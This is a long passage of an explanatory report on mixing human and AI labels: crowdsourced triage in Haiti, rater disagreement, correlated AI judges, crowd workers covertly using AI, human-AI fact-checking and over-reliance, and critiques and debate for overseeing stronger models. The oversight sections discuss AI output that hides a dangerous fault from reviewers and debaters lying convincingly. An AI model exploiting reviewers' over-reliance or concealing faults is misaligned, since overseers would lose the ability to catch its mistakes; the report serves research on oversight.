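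The model also doesn't account for how difficult a message is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compares the model with GLAD, which gives each labeller a score for ability and each item a score for difficulty. But GLAD assumes that a labeller is equally prone to every kind of error. This is a serious limitation for triage, because GLAD can't represent a nurse who rarely raises a false alarm but often misses an emergency.

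Dawid and Skene's method is still in use. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies it to anaesthetists' ratings of patients' health, and *AGORA* (2026) compares it with a new way of combining scores from AI judges. According to *AGORA*, the older method's accuracy is limited when quality is a matter of degree, because it sorts answers into a few classes of quality.

### Who labelled the messages from Haiti

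After the earthquake of January 2010, people in Haiti sent texts to a free number, 4636. Most were in Haitian Kreyòl, which few foreign responders could read. In an effort called Mission 4636, volunteers around the world translated the messages, sorted them into categories and marked their locations on a map. Paid workers in Haiti later took over.

*Scalable crisis relief* (Hester, Shaw and Biewald, 2010) describes the part of the work that ran on CrowdFlower, a commercial platform that normally gives each task to several workers and combines their answers. In the emergency there was little time, so most messages went to a single worker, and the company could not estimate accuracy from how often workers agreed.

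Some messages reached more than one worker, for instance because people sent the same text repeatedly. Once two categories that workers had used inconsistently or wrongly were excluded, agreement on these messages was highest for the emergency category, at 94%. One of the excluded categories was meant for reports of help already under way, such as a place where aid agencies were handing out food. The instructions didn't make this clear, and workers more often used it for requests for food. Taking the majority label would have kept the mistake, and Dawid and Skene's method would have lowered the estimated accuracy of any worker who understood the category correctly.

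Translating the messages required knowledge of products and places as well as the language. *Crowdsourced translation for emergency response in Haiti* (Munro, 2010) reproduces conversations from the volunteers' online chat room. One volunteer asked whether "akwatab" was short for drinkable water, and another explained that it was a pill for purifying water. Someone else needed the location of Thomassin, an area with no street names on Google's map. A volunteer who wrote, "I know this place like my pocket", gave them the coordinates.

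If only one volunteer in ten knows a word, a vote of three will usually get it wrong, and weighting the votes helps only if the person who knows the word is among the three. The chat room let that person share the answer with everyone else. It also made the volunteers' answers less independent, since a confident wrong answer could spread too. The benefit probably outweighed this drawback for slang and place names, because people who know the answer usually know that they know it.

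A group of students in Boston, most of whom couldn't read Kreyòl, mapped some of the messages separately. They took a median of over four hours to locate a message, compared with under five minutes for the Kreyòl speakers, who also had to translate it. The two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy improved when the students refined locations the Kreyòl speakers had already marked.

Robert Munro, who coordinated Mission 4636, objected in a 2012 post on Jungle Light Speed that earlier reports had given international organisations most of the credit, although only 5% of the messages had passed through software run by international non-profits. Most of the workers were Haitians living abroad, and paid workers in Haiti did a quarter of the processing.

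In Hester and colleagues' records, 89% of the workers whose location CrowdFlower could identify were in the United States and fewer than 2% were in Haiti. These figures don't necessarily contradict Munro's account, because an American address may belong to a Haitian living in Boston or Miami, and the company had no location for 42% of the workforce. CrowdFlower's own article also says that a work centre in Haiti took on a large part of the job. Munro and the CrowdFlower staff were all evaluating projects they had helped to run, so neither account is neutral, but Munro's explains more of the evidence.

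### Crowds and experts

The best-known argument for using crowds is that their combined answers can match an expert's. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) traces the popularity of crowdsourcing in language research to a 2008 study by Snow and colleagues, which found that they did so on a range of language tasks. Most adults can judge whether a sentence sounds angry, but not whether a headache in late pregnancy is dangerous. If most of them don't know that seeing spots is a warning sign, asking more people won't make their combined answer more accurate.

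Paid crowds also need supervision. Zhao and colleagues found that labels were markedly less accurate when a worker spent under 90 seconds on a batch of twelve tweets. The reference labels came partly from the crowd's own consensus, so the workers look somewhat more accurate than they were. Volunteers have less reason to rush, and in Haiti many had relatives among the people sending messages, but a health service can't count on such commitment every week. Its own nurses have the medical knowledge but little time. The service could reasonably have trained lay workers sort messages by topic and nurses judge urgency.

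### Why deferred messages get the worst labels

A service usually tests its labellers on ordinary messages, but the messages it defers to them are much harder on average. Suppose 10% of all messages are hard, and a labeller is right on 95% of the easy messages and 55% of the hard ones, or 91% overall. The classifier's predictions are uncertain mainly on hard messages, so these make up 80% of the messages it defers. The same labeller is right on only 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 63% of the deferred messages. A vote of three would raise accuracy to 66% on deferred messages, compared with 95% across all messages.

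Zhou and Li had an AI model propose triage labels, then revised 38% of the labels in their test set but only 15% in a small set they had picked for being clear. Selecting uncertain messages for training has the same drawback as deferring them to people, because the labels that influence the classifier most are also the most likely to be wrong.

The effect is weaker when different messages are hard for people and for the classifier. A message full of unfamiliar spellings may be hard for the classifier but clear to a nurse who speaks the language. Deferral works well in such cases. To find out how common they are, a service can have a second nurse label samples of deferred and ordinary messages, without seeing the first nurse's answers, and compare how often the two nurses agree on each kind.

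### Mistakes and legitimate disagreement

Some messages have no single right answer, although this report has assumed one so far. A request from Haiti for both food and water, for example, fits two categories equally well. Two nurses may also agree on the medical facts but disagree on whether a message can wait until morning, because one is more willing to accept a small risk. A vote would hide that difference, so the service would do better to discuss it and write down a rule.

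Labels alone often can't show whether a disagreement is a mistake. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines online posts that three people each labelled, focusing on the line between hate speech and merely offensive language. When the vote is two to one, the person in the minority may have misread the post or may draw that line differently. Keeping only the majority's answer treats a judgment about values as a fact, and classifiers trained on those majority labels were overconfident on the posts where people disagreed. The evidence comes from one dataset and one family of models.

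More information can help to distinguish careless or arbitrary labels from reasoned disagreement. If a labeller gives a different answer to the same message a week later, the cause is more likely to be carelessness or the lack of a firm view. If people from one region or profession consistently disagree with those from another, they probably have a reason.

### Disagreement about AI answers

The same problem affects the preference labels that developers use to train reward models, since often neither of the two answers being compared is objectively better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. In a July 2025 talk, *The Limits of Preferences*, Pyatkin argued that labelers often disagree because they hold different views rather than through error.

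A reward model usually gives each answer a single score *r*, and training fits the scores to the formula

probability that people prefer answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

When 60% of raters choose the first answer, the scores should differ by about 0.41, whatever caused the split. A developer's response should depend on the cause. If 60% of users like more detail, the developer should offer different users different answers. If the first answer is plainly better but four raters in five clicked at random (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6), the developer should find better raters. If nobody cares which answer they get and people slightly favour whichever appears on the left, the developer should discard the comparison.

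*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some raters pick an answer only because the task requires one. Standard training assumes that people have a preference about the answers, that the rating task captures it, and that combining the ratings recovers the truth when raters differ. Much recent work questions only the last of these assumptions. The paper argues that developers should first ask whether a given choice reflects a stable preference at all.

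*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends keeping every rater's label and choosing raters who resemble the people who will use the system. A reward model can then learn the range of opinion as well as the average. The paper also notes that developers of major models have published almost nothing about their raters' backgrounds or training since 2022, so outsiders usually can't tell whose preferences a model learned. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) likewise argues that the way developers combine labels determines which interpretations the model learns.

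These are good arguments for preserving disagreement about tone, length or values, but they don't apply to every split vote. If three out of five raters accept an invented quotation as real, the other two are right, and the split isn't a diversity of views worth preserving. Raters also share biases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a tendency to find longer answers more helpful and to prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. Shared biases like these lead raters to agree, so neither a vote nor a record of each rater's choices would reveal them, but fact-checking or comparing answers of equal length could.

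### Labels written by AI

A developer or health service can also have a language model write the labels. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) cites several studies in which models matched or outperformed crowd workers, mostly on text-labeling tasks that required little complex judgment. The models did well partly because crowd workers are a low standard to beat. Zhou and Li revised 38% of the triage labels, which suggests that a model can do much worse on medical messages, although the revisers were not clinicians and stronger models now exist.

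It costs little to ask nine models instead of one, but the extra votes add less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how strongly the mistakes of nine AI judges were correlated and found an average of 0.391, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical mistakes. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18,

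where *k* is the number of judges and ρ their average correlation. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. About half of the errors on these items consisted of choosing the label "contradiction" when it didn't apply, so the judges shared a particular bias as well as finding the same items hard.

Models make correlated mistakes partly because they have similar origins. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points to overlapping training data, shared designs and reused instructions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same developer or if both were highly accurate. Choosing the most accurate models for a panel may therefore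 make its votes less independent. Dawid and Skene's method can treat each model as a labeller, but correlated mistakes violate its main assumption, that labellers make mistakes independently, and it would give the most weight to the models that agree with one another.

### Crowd workers who use AI

Labels that appear to come from people may come from a language model. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025 and recorded when participants copied and pasted text. They flagged 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific as probable AI users, and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk, the marketplace that Zhao and colleagues had used for their tweets. The researchers could not confirm individual cases, but the gap between the platforms is too large to be due to chance.

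Blocking pasted text reduced AI use on Mechanical Turk but did not produce good data. Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. On Prolific, they flagged nobody in a group they had only asked not to use AI.

Researchers often notice AI-written answers in crowdsourced data, but their methods of detecting them are weak. Of the 100 people with relevant experience whom Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed, 44 had seen such answers in their own data. Many of the 44 treated unusually fast work as a sign of AI. However, the workers Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI typically took longer than the others, though that difference could be due to chance. A minimum time like the one Zhao and colleagues set would miss slow AI users, and a language model can easily answer control questions. Nine of the 155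 people who completed Velutharambath and colleagues' survey said they had used AI to fill in part of it.

Both studies concern written answers. A worker who only clicks "urgent" or "routine" pastes nothing, so copying AI labels would be harder to detect, and there is less evidence of how common it is. If workers used AI for labels at the same rates as for written answers, 93% of randomly formed groups of three Mechanical Turk workers would include at least two who used it, compared with about 2% on Prolific. When two workers in a group copy the same answer from a model, that answer wins the vote, and the service records it as the judgment of a human majority.

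## Dividing the rating of AI outputs between people and AI

When crowd workers copy their answers from a language model, the developer pays for human labels but gets AI ones. A developer can instead divide the work openly, with an AI rater judging most outputs and people judging the rest. Jain and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind, and their study is the closest counterpart in AI oversight to message triage. The AI rater corresponds to the message classifier and the paid raters to the nurses, and a confidence threshold determines whose answer is used.

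### Fact-checking 1,918 sentences

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The task was to decide whether each sentence was accurate. In the paper's example, a user asks why some lakes are green, the answer mentions phosphorus and nitrogen, and the sentence to check is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three trained fact-checkers judged every sentence, and their majority verdict became the reference label.

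The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on demonstrations by human fact-checkers. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations and explained what they showed about each claim. It then rated the whole sentence, which counted as accurate only if every claim in it was accurate.

To measure confidence, the researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence. They discarded runs that failed an automatic format check, which left about 33 on average. The majority verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of runs that produced it became the confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs produce the verdict "accurate", the rating is "accurate" and the confidence is 0.61. Because there are only two possible verdicts, confidence can't be lower than 0.5.

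Separately, 475 people recruited through Prolific, whom the researchers had not selected for fact-checking skill, rated the same sentences without help. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of the human raters was right on 80.6%. An appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote without explaining the difference, but the AI was more accurate by either figure. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people decided the sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower and the AI decided the rest. This threshold is close to the 0.60 that AIDR-SMS used to select messages for labelling, but only by coincidence.

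### Where the gain comes from

The threshold sent 280 sentences (14.6%) to people. The accuracy figures for the other 1,638 can be calculated from those in the paper.

| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI's accuracy | Accuracy of human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

People were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI on the sentences they decided, so the gain for the whole set is

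0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points,

or about 30 sentences. The AI alone made about 236 mistakes. Some 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that went to people, who brought the number down to 80. The other 125 were above the threshold, where no person had a say. Even perfect human raters could therefore have raised the accuracy of the whole system only to 93.5%.

At 5.5 ratings each, the 280 sentences needed about 1,540 ratings. The raters completed about 25 ratings an hour, so the work took roughly 60 hours, or two hours for each of the 30 mistakes avoided. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake is, as in the cost rule for triage.

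The division of labour needs two conditions, the first of which is that the AI's confidence must be related to its accuracy. If confidence had been unrelated to accuracy, the AI would have been right on about 87.7% of any 280 sentences and people on 80.6%, so sending those sentences to people would have lowered overall accuracy by about one percentage point.

People's accuracy must also fall less than the AI's on the cases where the AI has low confidence, and by enough that people rate those cases more accurately than the AI does. Between the high-confidence and low-confidence sentences, the AI's accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points and the human majority's by 11. If people found the same sentences just as hard, human help would not improve the ratings of even a perfectly calibrated AI.

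Jain and colleagues picked 0.62 after seeing how well every threshold worked on these same sentences, so the 89.3% is probably a little too high. The combination also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds below 0.74, so a lucky choice is unlikely to explain the whole gain. When the researchers later collected new human ratings, the same threshold gave 90.3%. This is a useful check on the raters, but the sentences and the AI's answers were the same.

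### Showing people the AI's work

When the AI is unsure about a sentence, the person rating it could start from scratch or see what the AI found. The AI's help might save the rater a search, but the AI is wrong on about 40% of these sentences. *Over-reliance* means following an AI's advice when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues measured it by checking whether, on the sentences the AI got wrong, people did worse with its help than without it.

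The study compared ten groups of about 72 raters each. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. Some saw only search results, while others also saw the quotations the AI had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. One group saw two opposing arguments, as in a debate.

Evidence with search results was the only kind of help that made individual raters significantly more accurate on the 280 sentences. The table compares it with a fuller display. The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in the row, since the paper doesn't state it.

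| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

With the fuller display, raters were much more accurate when the AI was right and much less accurate when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have thought the display harmless. But the drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong matters more, because the purpose of asking a person is to catch the AI's mistakes.

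Raters also over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict and confidence without any reasoning. Showing only the verdict also lowered raters' accuracy on cases the AI got wrong, but the drop could have been due to chance. Raters over-relied on the AI even though every display warned that the information might be misleading. In a further test, raters were offered a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

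Raters did not over-rely on the AI when they used the debate display, but they were no more accurate than without help, even when the AI's own verdict was right. The display contained about twice as much text as the next longest one, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored it. They note that they had not trained the model to argue both sides, so the result is weak evidence against debate in general.

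Showing raters only the evidence probably worked best because it left the conclusion to them. An AI can find the right web page and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Raters who see only the page can reach the right conclusion themselves, but adding a confident explanation may lead them to stop checking the page.

The researchers then collected enough evidence-assisted ratings for a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the accuracy of the whole system to 91.3%. However, people from all the earlier rounds could take part, so some of this improvement may have come from practice.

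### When raters get better

A final round supports that suspicion. By then the pool of raters had more experience of fact-checking, and their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all 1,918 sentences. Combining the AI's ratings with those of unassisted people now gave an accuracy of 90.3%. Giving people evidence raised this only to 90.5%, and the effect on the low-confidence sentences was not statistically significant.

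The fullest display, with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now lowered the accuracy of individual ratings on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Bad advice reduces better raters' accuracy more, because they would more often have been right without it. A developer who chose a display by testing it on newcomers would have to test it again a few months later. The developer would also have to retest it when the AI rater improves, since its remaining mistakes may be harder for people to catch.

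### A test on nine kinds of question

Jain also led a follow-up study on a wider range of tasks, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). It used 1,886 questions from nine existing test collections covering general knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception detection. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and the human raters were again members of the public.

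The researchers left out one collection that was too easy for the AI and chose their thresholds on a separate part of the data, which made the test stricter than the first study's. On the remaining 952 questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. The best way of dividing the questions between the AI and people was right 69.3% of the time. The gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone, or about four questions, could easily be due to chance.

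People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect division would have answered about 78% correctly. Nearly all of this potential gain went unused because both conditions failed to some extent. In the deception tests, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Even on the questions where its confidence was lowest, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and unassisted people 28.4%. The AI's lead on these questions was about nine points, down from at least 19.

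In Hidden Agenda, one of the deception tests, people were better at recognising social manipulation and the AI was better at recognising technical threats. A rule based on confidence can't use this difference, but one that considered the type of question might.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the low-confidence questions, this raised people's accuracy to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's own answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller rise may be due to chance. The researchers call this over-reliance, but the evidence is weaker than in the first study because people did no worse with the suggestions than they would have without them. People did tend to favor the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

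In another arrangement, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones and sent the ones it was least sure of to people. This helped with long documents and web searches, but not with detecting deception. If a conversation was about gardening, the smaller questions covered the gardening advice but not whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously. People can't catch a problem if the AI leaves it out of the smaller questions.

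These results show that the success in fact-checking depended on features of that task, and developers can't assume that other tasks share them. Gains could still be larger with experts or with other models.

### HyPER and the best mix of labels

In fact-checking, researchers can compare human and AI labels with reference labels to measure which are right more often. Preference questions often have no right answer. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore judged a set of labels by the reward model trained on it. Their system, HyPER, predicts which mix of human and AI labels will produce the best reward model.

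To develop HyPER, researchers first built MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 comparisons between two answers, each labelled by both people and GPT-4. *Hybrid preferences*, a post by Miranda (2024) for the research institute Ai2, describes the next steps. For a given mix of human and AI labels, the researchers counted how many of the comparisons labelled by people had certain characteristics, such as a long prompt or two similar answers. They also trained a reward model on that mix and measured its performance on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. They then fitted a quadratic regression to predict the test result from the counts. HyPER can use this regression to score new mixes without training a reward model on each, and it selects the mix with the highest predicted result.

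The squared terms in the regression matter because they allow the best mix to lie between the extremes. Take an invented example with only one count, in which *h* is the percentage of comparisons with human labels and the predicted score is

70 + 0.16h − 0.002h².

The reward model scores 70 when the AI labels all the comparisons, 66 when people label them all, and 73.2 when people label 40% and the AI labels the rest. Having people label more than 40% makes the reward model worse, possibly because they label those additional comparisons less consistently than the AI does.

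Reward models trained on the mixes of human and AI labels that HyPER selected scored 7 to 13% higher on RewardBench than models trained on only human or only AI labels. Their advantage was 2 to 3% when picking the best of several answers from a language model. For MultiPref, a mix with human labels on about 37% of the comparisons beat a fully human-labelled dataset. HyPER also worked on preference datasets it had not learned from.

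Human labels helped most on prompts that raised a moderate safety concern or were moderately complex, with a moderate number of goals and constraints. Miranda suggests that simple prompts may not need a person, while the most complex ones may be at least as hard for people as for the AI. If so, a rule that sent people the hardest cases would waste much of their time. This is consistent with the fact-checking results, where people helped only because they could still judge the sentences that the AI found difficult.

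HyPER has a large initial cost because it can't learn anything until a developer has thousands of comparisons labeled by both people and AI. Any savings therefore come with later datasets. The best mix of human and AI labels will also change as AI raters improve, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Both tests measured how well the reward model ranks answers, so they don't show whether a chatbot trained with it would behave better.

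### Finding the AI's probable mistakes

A developer can also let an AI label everything and ask people to correct the labels that look wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this, developed at Microsoft. GPT-4o first picks the better answer in every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on these labels. If the reward model scores GPT-4o's preferred answer much higher than the other, the label fits the general pattern and is probably right. If the two scores are close, or the rejected answer scores higher, the label is suspect.

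RLTHF automatically reverses the labels that conflict most with the reward model and sends the next most suspect ones to people. It then trains a new reward model on the human labels and the more trustworthy AI labels, and repeats the process.

On a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, GPT-4o's preferences matched people's 74.7% of the time. With human labels on 6% of the comparisons, RLTHF's reward model reached 89.6% agreement. A language model trained on the resulting labels beat an earlier version of itself in 58.1% of comparisons, according to an AI judge. The figure was 55.7% with all-human labels and 52.5% when people labeled the same number of comparisons chosen at random.

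Random placement did so little because, if about 25 in every 100 AI labels are wrong, human labels on a random 6% of the comparisons will correct only one or two of them. Selection can't explain the whole improvement, because even if every human label corrected a mistake, only six labels in 100 would change, and accuracy rose by 15 points. Most of the gain must come from the reward model applying what it learns from the corrections to other comparisons.

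This depended on two further steps. RLTHF counted each human label four times in training and left out many doubtful AI labels. In a test with a quarter of the data, the reward model's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 87.7% after five rounds with both steps, but only to 75.8% without them. The comparison added the random labels to the AI's without either step, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from choosing the right cases for people and how much from using their labels well.

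*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes another way to get more out of human labels. The AI models that label new comparisons receive nearly the same guidelines as the human labellers, plus up to eight labelled examples from a trusted set, so each human label can influence many AI labels instead of replacing just one.

### Does active selection beat random selection?

In studies from 2025 and 2026, active learning did better than picking comparisons at random only with some selection rules. Choosing the comparisons a model is most uncertain about has no reliable advantage, but some other rules have done much better than random selection.

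*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a method called Active Preference Learning. It picks the prompts on which the language model's answers are least predictable, and then the pairs of answers with the largest estimated difference in quality. The researchers used labels on these pairs for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Across several models, tasks and AI judges, the method gave no consistent improvement over random selection, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

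Active selection did have one benefit when the researchers trained Gemma-2B, a small and rather fragile model, to avoid harmful answers. It kept the model's general abilities almost unchanged, while random selection sometimes ruined them. The difference was much smaller with stronger models. None of the models had more than 7 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how the two methods compare on the largest ones.

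*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared more selection rules. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers, and a rule picked two of them for an AI judge to compare. The researchers then used the judge's labels to train a language model and, separately, a reward model. The table shows how much higher each model scored than the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

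| Selection rule | Language model, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two probably good answers (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One probably good and one probably bad (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Picking the most uncertain pairs was clearly worse than picking at random for training the language model. It was slightly better for the reward model, but by less than the 0.02 that the researchers treat as meaningful. The last two rules, which are designed to select pairs with a large difference in quality, gave the best results on both measures. The language model performed better with 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons selected by these rules than with 60,000 selected at random.

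The formula that links reward scores to preferences helps to explain this. If two answers differ by 0.1 in score, people should prefer the higher-scoring one 52% of the time, so a single label is close to random. If they differ by 3, people should prefer the higher-scoring one 95% of the time. A close pair is uncertain because the answers are about equally good, so a label teaches the model little, as with "Pls help am worried".

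But Oh and colleagues also favoured pairs with a large difference in quality and found no gain, possibly because both answers came from the same model. Melikidze and colleagues could pair a strong model's answer with a weak one's, which gave them a much wider choice. However, their method requires 30 models to answer every prompt before the selection begins. It saves labels but not computing time, so it makes most sense when labels come from expensive experts. The experiment used no human labels, and people may find some pairs harder to compare than an AI judge does.

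Selection has also helped with training data for models that score the individual steps of a solution. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), a model trained on 256,000 actively selected examples did better than one trained on the same number picked at random from a pool of over a million.

Any rule that uses a reward model's uncertainty depends on how well the model estimates that uncertainty. *RewardUQ* found that researchers had mostly adopted one method of estimating it without comparing alternatives. The size of the reward model and the model it started from had the largest effect on the quality of the estimates, and most earlier studies could have made better choices. Some failures of active selection may therefore be due to poor uncertainty estimates rather than a bad selection rule.

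### Choosing whose preferences to ask about

Uncertainty selection has the same weakness for preferences as it has for messages, since it misses confident mistakes. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, address this by using other models to look for them. A small language model predicts which of two answers a particular person would prefer, and three other models make their own predictions. If *p* is the small model's probability that the person prefers the first answer and *q* is the average of the other three, the small model's expected squared error is

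q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

When the small model is completely unsure (*p* = 0.5), the score is 0.25 whatever the other models predict. When *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2, the score is 0.65, so a comparison on which the small model is confident but probably wrong ranks above one on which it is merely unsure. When *p* and *q* are both 0.9, the score is only 0.09, so the comparison has low priority. This ranking works only if the other models don't share the small model's mistakes.

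The researchers obtained true labels for 20% of the comparisons and kept the small model's predictions for the rest. When the new rule selected which comparisons received true labels, training on this mixture achieved 75 to 86% of the improvement that true labels for every comparison would have brought. Selecting by the small model's own uncertainty achieved 40 to 49%. The new rule also beat random selection. Active Preference Learning, the method Oh and colleagues had tested, produced less accurate sets of labels than random selection.

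The percentages make the differences look larger than they are. On average, the trained model's score for predicting preferences was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points higher with the new rule than with the best of the older methods. The study also used profiles with artificial preferences in place of people, and real people may be less predictable.

The researchers could also give some people's preferences more weight. When they doubled the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the profiles, that group received more than a third of the labels. Its preferences were then much better represented, but average representation across all profiles fell, as did representation of the worst-represented profiles. A second setting, which favours whoever is currently worst represented, reduced these losses but also reduced the chosen group's gain.

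## When the person cannot judge the case

Deferral depends on the person judging the case better than the machine, as a nurse usually does with a text message. But a mathematician who receives a 200-page proof from a model may need months to check it, and a programmer may approve a change to thousands of lines of code without finding the fault in it. A model can write some proofs in a language that a program can check, but most work can't be checked this way.

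### Doctors and an AI on the same cases

The assumption that a person can judge the case is weakening in medicine too. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that asks questions about a patient, orders tests and names a diagnosis. It found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 36% of those cases when they used textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they didn't. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

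All the cases were simulations. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. Each case opened with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or the AI could then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file released only the findings they asked for, and made up plausible results for tests missing from the file. Another model graded the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of the released findings, objected to eight and agreed that none had revealed the diagnosis.

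The study compared MAI-DxO with individual physicians rather than with the specialist teams that would normally take on such hard cases. It also measured only diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether patients would do better. Most comparisons of doctors and AI share this weakness, according to the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026). An earlier study in *Science* did include real emergency department cases, and an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in it, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

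With results like these, deferring cases to a generalist can gain little. MAI-DxO was wrong on about 52 of the 304 hard cases. Suppose we could use its confidence to identify 30 cases of which it got only nine (30%) right. Physicians who kept their average of 36% would get about 11 right, so deferring these cases would gain two correct diagnoses. If the 30 cases were also harder than average for physicians, deferral would probably reduce the number of correct diagnoses.

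However, the physicians had to find each diagnosis themselves, and checking a diagnosis that somebody else proposes can be much easier. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare infection can still order the test that confirms it. Critiques, debate and splitting a task into parts all rely on this difference between finding an answer and checking one, and use AI to make the checking even easier.

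### Critiques

Suppose a health service asks an AI model to rewrite the program that sorts its text messages. The model returns 6,000 lines of code, which pass the service's existing tests but contain one dangerous fault. If the classifier doesn't respond in time, one part of the program records the message's risk as 0, meaning "no score". Another part treats 0 as the lowest possible risk and puts the message at the bottom of the nurses' list. A competent programmer with one afternoon to review the code would probably miss the fault, because the two lines that cause it are thousands of lines apart.

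A *critique* is a written account of the faults a model finds in an output. Here it might point to the two lines and explain that urgent messages will drop to the bottom of the list whenever the classifier is slow. Instead of searching through 6,000 lines, the programmer can check this in a few minutes by switching the classifier off, sending a test message about heavy bleeding and seeing where it appears in the list.

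*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier work which found that model-written critiques help people notice flaws in summaries and code, but that critics sometimes invent problems. Larger models are better critics, but their own answers are harder to criticise. Jain and colleagues add that CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find mistakes in code, did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than it did alone.

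Elasky and colleagues used a weaker AI model in place of the human reviewer. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second instance of the same model agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the judge was given only the first model's defence of its own answer. The researchers scored the judge by averaging its F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions.

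Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. It raised the score of one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, by 14 points. Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, while its stronger partner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%. In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points. Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement brought no measurable improvement.

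The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also checked solutions far less often when they had a critique, and mostly summarised it. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but a developer can test for both conditions before using critiques.

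### Debate

In a *debate*, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that honest argument would be the best way to win.

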